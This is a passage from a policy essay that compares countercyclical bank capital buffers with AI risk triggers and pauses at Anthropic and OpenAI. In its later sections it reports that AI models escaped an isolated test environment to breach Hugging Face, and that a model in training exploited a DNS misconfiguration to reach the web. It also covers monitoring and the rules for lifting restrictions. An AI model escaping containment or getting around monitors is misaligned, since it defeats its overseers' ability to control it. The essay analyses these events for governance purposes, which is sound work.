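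The column concedes that European authorities have raised their buffers for a decade, and it cites no bad market reaction to any of those increases. Its best argument, that an increase signals risk, depends on zero being the normal rate. When the Bank of England doubled its normal rate in December 2019, for instance, it was not warning about risk. The column itself acknowledges that some countries raise the buffer because times are good.

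A higher floor for the stress capital buffer would also lack the countercyclical buffer's one distinguishing feature, that an authority can cut it to zero for every bank on the day a crisis starts. But a buffer already at zero cannot be cut. If the Fed will never raise the rate, abolishing the rule would not make American banks less resilient, so the case for keeping the rule depends on the Fed being willing to use it.

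### A positive rate in normal times

The Bank of England was the first authority to adopt a positive neutral rate, which it initially put at around 1%. Authorities that followed gave the Basel Committee broadly similar reasons for doing so.

Many regulators now keep a buffer in normal times to protect against shocks unrelated to domestic credit, such as COVID-19. Miettinen and Nier also cite evidence that banks have suffered substantial losses in crises that did not follow a boom.

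Regulators that keep a buffer in normal times doubt that they will recognise a boom in time. An authority that already requires 1% before it sees any warning has less to add later. The example bank from the section on notice would need about a year less to build the full 2.5% from its profits if it started at 1% instead of zero.

Regulators also want more of the capital that banks hold to be releasable. Banks are reluctant to let their capital fall into a buffer that remains in force, because that limits their payouts and might worry investors. They seem more willing to lend when the authority removes the requirement. Several studies of the 2020 releases in Hong Kong, Britain and the EU find that the releases supported lending more at banks close to their requirements than at banks far above them. Governments were also supporting borrowers at the time, so those results are hard to generalise.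 There is a little older evidence from Slovenia, which cut its banks' requirements by nearly one percentage point on average around 2008. Firms whose bank had gained one extra percentage point of room received 11% more credit.

A positive neutral rate has another advantage, which matters more to officials than to banks. Officials don't have to prove that a crisis is coming before banks start to hold the buffer, and the burden of proof shifts to whoever wants a lower rate.

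In November 2024 the Basel Committee counted at least 17 jurisdictions, among its own members and the EU, that had adopted a neutral rate or were in the process of doing so.

| Neutral rate | In force by November 2024 | Planned at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Netherlands, Sweden, United Kingdom | Poland (September 2026) |
| 1.5% | Ireland | |
| 1% | Australia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Estonia, Hong Kong, Lithuania | Slovenia (January 2025), Latvia (June 2025), Hungary (July 2025), South Africa (January 2026), Spain (October 2026) |
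| 0.5% | | Greece (October 2026) |

If every authority kept to this timetable, all 17 had their full neutral rate in force by 1 October 2026. South Africa is the least certain case, because it had only proposed its rule when the Committee compiled the list. Denmark and Norway do something similar without naming a target. They activate the buffer early in the cycle, after judging that risks may be starting to build, whereas a country with a neutral rate doesn't need to make that judgement.

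Regulators set the rates partly by calculation and partly by judgment. The Dutch central bank chose 2% so that the required capital would be in proportion to the worst cumulative loss the country's banks suffered between 2007 and 2016, which was €12 billion. It also wanted a buffer large enough to release in two stages. Britain bases its neutral rate on stress tests, past losses and academic research, and applies it when indicators of financial vulnerability are near their long-run averages. Hong Kong's law had allowed a buffer only when credit growth was excessive, so legislators had to change it in 2023 before the regulator could keep one in normal times.

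Authorities phase in the buffer with the usual notice, often in steps. Poland planned 1% for September 2025 and 2% a year later, and Greece planned 0.25% and then 0.5%. Miettinen and Nier advise authorities to start once banks are profitable and a shortage of capital no longer limits lending, and to be ready to pause. They don't think authorities should wait for the credit gap to recover, because that could take many years. For countries with poor data, they suggest an even simpler rule, with a fixed positive rate in normal times and zero under stress.

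The Basel Committee has not asked authorities to keep a buffer in normal times. Its *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates* (2022) supported voluntary neutral rates, provided that authorities kept to the existing minimum requirements and other buffers, and accepted that some would find them inappropriate. In its 2024 survey, the Committee took no view on their merits compared with other tools. That year it also added to its principles for bank supervision, as an additional criterion, that the law should let authorities demand capital they can later release. The International Monetary Fund has gone further and recommended a neutral rate to several countries, including Belgium, Finland and Luxembourg, none of which is on the Committee's list.

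### Whether the neutral rate is just a permanent increase

A buffer that is positive whenever risks are ordinary will be positive most of the time, and critics can fairly call that a higher capital requirement under another name. Miettinen and Nier accept that total requirements rise unless the authority cuts other requirements. Britain made such a cut in 2016 and included another in its 2019 plans. In the other countries, whether the total rises depends on local choices.

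The total buffer in a boom also depends on why an authority keeps a neutral rate. Suppose an authority would have set 2% in a boom and now adopts a neutral rate of 1%. If the neutral rate is an early start on the same buffer, the boom rate is still 2%. If it covers a different set of shocks, the authority may add the two and ask for 3%. The Basel Committee found both approaches in use. When the two rates are added, the buffer could exceed the 2.5% that foreign authorities must match, which would give foreign banks an advantage over domestic ones.

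Most banks choose to keep some capital above their requirements, and a bank that trusts the authority to release the buffer in a crisis may also offset the increase by keeping less of this extra capital. It then holds about as much capital as before, so the requirement costs it little but also adds little to its ability to absorb losses. However, the bank can no longer pay out the capital that now counts toward the requirement to shareholders in a good year.

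The estimated cost is small. The studies that Miettinen and Nier collect suggest that one extra percentage point of capital lowers GDP by at most 0.02% to 0.35% and raises lending rates by less than 0.3 percentage points. Swiss mortgage rates rose by 0.08 percentage points for each percentage point of buffer. Some studies find larger effects on small banks with little spare capital and on the small firms that borrow from them.

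A rough calculation shows how much benefit would justify keeping a buffer in normal times. If an authority has reason to release the buffer once every 20 years, holding one percentage point of capital costs between 0.4% and 7% of a year's GDP between releases, so a release has to save at least that much output to be worthwhile. Almost any crisis would meet the low estimate, but only a severe one would meet the high estimate. The Bank of England released its buffer, or cancelled a pending increase, twice in four years, and if such occasions came every ten years, the required saving would halve. But the 2016 shock was much milder than a banking crisis, so a release then would also have saved less.

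## Who sets, overrides and lifts an AI trigger

Bank regulators who departed from the buffer guide were making decisions about banks that were not their own. Under most AI triggers, the developer sets the threshold, tests its own model against it, decides how to respond to the results and can change the rule later. GovAI counts twelve companies that have adopted frameworks of this kind, starting with Anthropic.

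### Who decides now

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July lists four thresholds. Two cover help with making chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage, and one covers models that automate research.

Until February 2026 Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. It now promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both involving a model that can automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic clearly leads the field, and the delay lasts until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses the lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and the delay lasts until Anthropic matches them. If a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, neither promise applies,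 although Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic's reason is that a developer that stops alone lets the least careful companies set the pace and loses its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. So the old pledge bound Anthropic less than many readers thought.

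Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its scaling policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks.

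At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI may loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), but it has promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure anyone must be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

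Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission decides whether a model above the computation threshold is an exception. Developers have more discretion over how they meet the testing and reporting duties that follow. The EU's code of practice, finished in July 2025, describes these duties in detail, and each company that signs it defines its own risk tiers and decides which are acceptable.

The code has still affected what OpenAI watches for. In 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the law, has a risk tier for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the EU code specifies. A company can drop a risk from its own policy more easily than from a code it has signed.

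| Trigger | Who decides | Is the threshold public? | Who receives an explanation of a departure? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank buffer | National authority | Yes, as a common formula | The public | In the banking union, the European Central Bank, which can add to the rate |
| Anthropic's policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, in words | The public, in a later report with redactions | Outside reviewers, for some reports |
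| OpenAI's framework | Company leadership | Yes, in words | The public, if OpenAI loosens a rule because of a rival | A committee of the board |
| EU AI Act | The Commission on which models count, developers on their own risk tiers | Yes, as a number for training computation | The Commission | The Commission |

### The developer as judge of its own model

Developers know their models best. They can test a model during training, before any outsider sees it, and change the tests when the old ones stop working. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them first.

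They can also act fastest. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) that OpenAI has built a "control room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. The control is built into the systems that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each project having its own off switch.

Giving the decision to a government also has dangers. Mehta warns that officials could use safety reports to monitor companies' capabilities for other purposes, demand back doors or punish companies that fall out of political favour. He would limit by law what officials may do with the data and require legislators to renew the regime periodically.

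The main objection to leaving the decision with developers is that a developer pays for a safeguard itself but bears only part of the harm it prevents. Under the cost formula used earlier to set a threshold, the example safeguard was worthwhile if the probability of harm, p, exceeded 2%. If the developer would bear only a share s of the loss, through lawsuits and lost customers, the formula becomes

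p > K / (s × e × L)

With s at one tenth, the developer's threshold is 20%. Between 2% and 20%, the safeguard would be worthwhile for the public but not financially worthwhile for the developer. Managers may care about more than profit, and OpenAI did stop profitable work in 2026. But the developer still has a financial incentive to go without the safeguard, and competition strengthens that incentive.

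A bank regulator doesn't profit from lending or pay for the capital, but raising the buffer hurts it politically, which may be one reason why so many regulators left the buffer at zero. Moving the decision on an AI trigger out of the company would therefore remove a financial bias, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone acts.

A company that enforces its own rules can loosen them after falling short, which a bank can't do with its capital buffer. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported four failures to comply. In one, it finished its evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. In another, its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the required safety margin, which was meant to warn of a dangerous capability before models had scaled up sixfold. The next version of the policy extended the deadline to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with a general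 requirement. Anthropic had reasons for both changes, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. It also disclosed the failures voluntarily.

The threshold for automating AI research has changed too. Anthropic counts it as crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. For example, if effective training scale normally grows 9-fold in a year, a doubled pace would mean 81-fold growth. Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it in July to exclude cases where AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes.

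METR's October estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled almost exactly meets this threshold. But METR compared the current pace with that of a recent period, while Anthropic compares it with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without significant help from AI. Whether the trigger has fired therefore depends partly on the baseline, which Anthropic chooses.

### How OpenAI imposed and lifted its pauses

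OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026. The table's main sources are OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) for the summer and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* for the autumn. In reinforcement learning, a model is trained by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for success.

| What prompted the stop | What OpenAI stopped | What it did before resuming | How long it lasted |
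|---|---|---|---|
| The July breach of Hugging Face | Frontier models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Isolated the work more strictly and reviewed each workload separately | Varied, and much of the work on Astra was still paused on 18 August |
| The breach, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Hardened and attacked its own research environments, and widened monitoring | Two weeks |
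| The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards | Until 28 August |
| A model in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Patched flaws and cut off internet access during training | 11 days |

The capability threshold explains only part of this. OpenAI's broadest stop in July followed an incident and came before OpenAI had placed any model at the Critical level. The September stop also followed an incident. A policy with only capability thresholds would have had no rule for either stop.

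Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing development once a model reached Critical. But the framework requires a pause only if OpenAI judges that its safeguards do not "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In August, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before it had confirmed the Critical rating.

OpenAI hadn't published any conditions for restarting before it stopped. It defined the new security requirements over the following weeks, while work was on hold. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed, as a general condition, that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power.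 OpenAI called this an aspiration and conceded that AI safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power.

OpenAI's own staff and models did most of the checking, and the August checks missed a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system. On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI described its hardened environments, a model in training exploited the misconfiguration to get limited access to the web. OpenAI had also kept some connections open after the July breach for logging, metrics and authentication. When it had its own models attack these services, they found vulnerabilities in almost every one.

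A few quiet weeks would have given OpenAI little evidence that the problem was solved. The July and September breaches were about ten weeks apart. If breaches happened at random at that rate, there would be an 82% chance (e<sup>−0.2</sup>) of two quiet weeks even if nothing had improved, and it would take about 30 quiet weeks for that chance to fall to 5%. Two breaches are too few to estimate a rate, but the calculation shows why waiting is a poor test.

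Deliberate attacks produce evidence faster. If 300 independent attempts to break out all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of success per attempt is about 1%. Copies of one model tend to overlook the same flaws, so their attempts aren't independent, and other models and outside testers should take part.

OpenAI ended the September pause by resuming training without live internet access, and said it would keep that restriction until it considered its safeguards adequate. In November it still held that this was the responsible approach. It hasn't set a public test for lifting the restriction, so outsiders can't tell when the condition has been met.

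### Explaining each departure

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the nearest AI counterpart to a bank regulator's public explanation. Anthropic promises to publish one every three to six months. Each report covers whether Anthropic's models have crossed a threshold, whether its safeguards meet its own recommendations for the industry, why the benefits justify the remaining risk, and any noteworthy changes in safeguards since the last report.

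These explanations can arrive late. A report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier, so if Anthropic weakened a safeguard just after that date, the public might not hear of it until the next report, up to seven months later. At a 4-month doubling time, the time horizon grows 3.4-fold in seven months. Anthropic promises a faster analysis for new models, within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

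Outside reviewers' comments may also come after Anthropic has acted, because reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic must commission a review only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic itself decides whether both conditions hold, though the Trust can also request a review.

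California's SB 53, signed in 2025, is stricter in requiring a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But Anthropic and OpenAI both handle legal compliance in documents separate from their better-known safety policies, so the law may not cover changes to those policies.

Under a closer copy of guided discretion, developers would publish the threshold, test result and decision for each model, and explain any decision milder than the threshold called for. Some explanations would help attackers, for example by revealing that a particular safeguard is easy to defeat, a problem bank regulators seldom have. In those cases, the developer could send a regulator the full explanation before using the model, publish a shorter one at the same time, and release the details once it had fixed the weakness.

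### Safeguards that stay on

Bank regulators adopted a positive neutral rate partly because they doubted they would recognise a boom in time. OpenAI's experience supports the same reasoning for AI. Before July, it concentrated its monitoring on frontier reinforcement learning and models in internal use, which it considered riskiest, but the Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

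This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the OpenAI inference (running models) that it covers. A year of it therefore uses about as much computing as a pause of all that inference would leave idle in ten and a half weeks. This comparison leaves out the delay a pause would cause to everything that depends on the work, and the problems monitoring may catch that no trigger would have anticipated.

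Anthropic has promised to keep its existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons, or replace them with something at least as strong, whatever the latest evaluation finds. These protections include programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, controls on who may bypass the screening, and rewards for people who report ways around it.

Mehta would put a similar floor into his formula for compute-at-risk by giving every model above a certain capability a minimum value for reach. Without it, a model that developers keep isolated would score near zero because it has almost no reach. The floor matters because isolation can fail, as it did when the models that breached Hugging Face escaped from an isolated test environment.

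Regulators set the neutral rate partly to have a buffer they could release in a crisis. An AI floor lacks that benefit, because switching off monitoring in an emergency doesn't make anyone more resilient. Its burden therefore has to be justified by what it prevents while it is in force.

### Matching other developers and other countries

Under reciprocity, a country that raises its bank buffer raises the standard for foreign lenders too. OpenAI's rule about rivals does the opposite, since a careless competitor can lead OpenAI to lower its standards. Anthropic will match its competitors when all of them are careful. If only one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up but not necessarily a delay.

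Governments could apply a trigger wherever people use a model, just as a bank's buffer rate depends on where its borrowers are. The AI Act already works this way for models sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based. This approach doesn't work for models that companies use only internally, which Mehta notes remain largely outside any formal regime. Such models can also do damage in countries where nobody has sold them. The developer's home country would have to impose the trigger, and other countries would need reason to trust that it had done so.

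Bank regulators can also match each other by copying a buffer rate, whereas AI thresholds differ between companies. Anthropic's list has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so a model with Astra's hacking skills could reach OpenAI's Critical level without setting off any of Anthropic's triggers. Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI has asked for international standards that define high-quality evidence and set baselines for safeguards. Both companies would benefit from rules that bind their competitors.

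Mehta thinks a baseline shared by the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would do much to stop developers from moving to lenient countries. Governments could start by recognising each other's findings. If one country's evaluator found that a model had crossed a shared threshold, the others would apply at least the same safeguard to it. They would probably insist on a limit to this commitment, as bank regulators did, because few governments would let a foreign agency ban a product.

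### Whether to lift restrictions slowly

There are several reasons to treat AI restrictions like the bank buffer, giving notice before they start but letting them end as soon as they are lifted. Developers need time to build safeguards. A pause can also stop the research that would make models safer, which is why OpenAI moved its safety work to the new secure environments first. A company that pauses for long may fall behind a less careful rival. If restrictions are hard to remove, developers also have more reason to hide the results that would trigger them. Mehta raises a related danger, that companies may race to pass a milestone before stricter rules arrive.

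Banks need the capital released from the buffer in a slump, whereas an AI restriction prevents harm while it is in force, and lifting it seldom relieves an emergency. AI capability also doesn't recede, so only better safeguards or defences justify lifting a restriction. The main exception is when defenders need a restricted model to counter attackers who already have a similar one. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, so a rule should let officials quickly open access to vetted defenders.

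A developer that keeps a restriction too long loses time, but lifting one too early may do permanent damage, depending on how quickly someone can reimpose it.

| Restriction | How fast someone can reimpose it | Evidence needed to lift it |
|---|---|---|
| On a training run inside the company | Within about an hour of an alert | Repeated failed attempts to break out, with monitoring on |
| On customers' access through the company's servers | Quickly, though misuse may already have happened | The same, plus a trial with a small group of users |
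| On publishing the model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy | Never | The strongest, because nobody can recall the copies |

The hour in the first row combines two 30-minute periods in OpenAI's procedure. OpenAI aims to alert the responsible teams within 30 minutes of its monitoring system picking up a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue. The procedure also makes a mistaken restart easy to undo, provided that the monitors notice the problem.

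For AI, the buffer's order should mostly be reversed, with restrictions taking effect at once and being lifted in steps as evidence accumulates. Developers should still get advance notice of safeguards that take months to build.

The AI Act already has a slow procedure for lifting a designation. A developer whose model the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. That is a long wait if the designation was a mistake, but the Act's duties don't stop the company from selling the model. A ban on release would need a much faster appeal.

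The rule also has to specify who may lift the restriction. An outside evaluator should have to agree before a developer resumes work that a published threshold stopped, because the developer has the most to gain from a favourable reading of the evidence. But developers should keep control of the pauses they start themselves, as long as they publish why they stopped and the evidence on which they resumed. If OpenAI had needed a regulator's permission to restart in August, it might have hesitated to stop in July.
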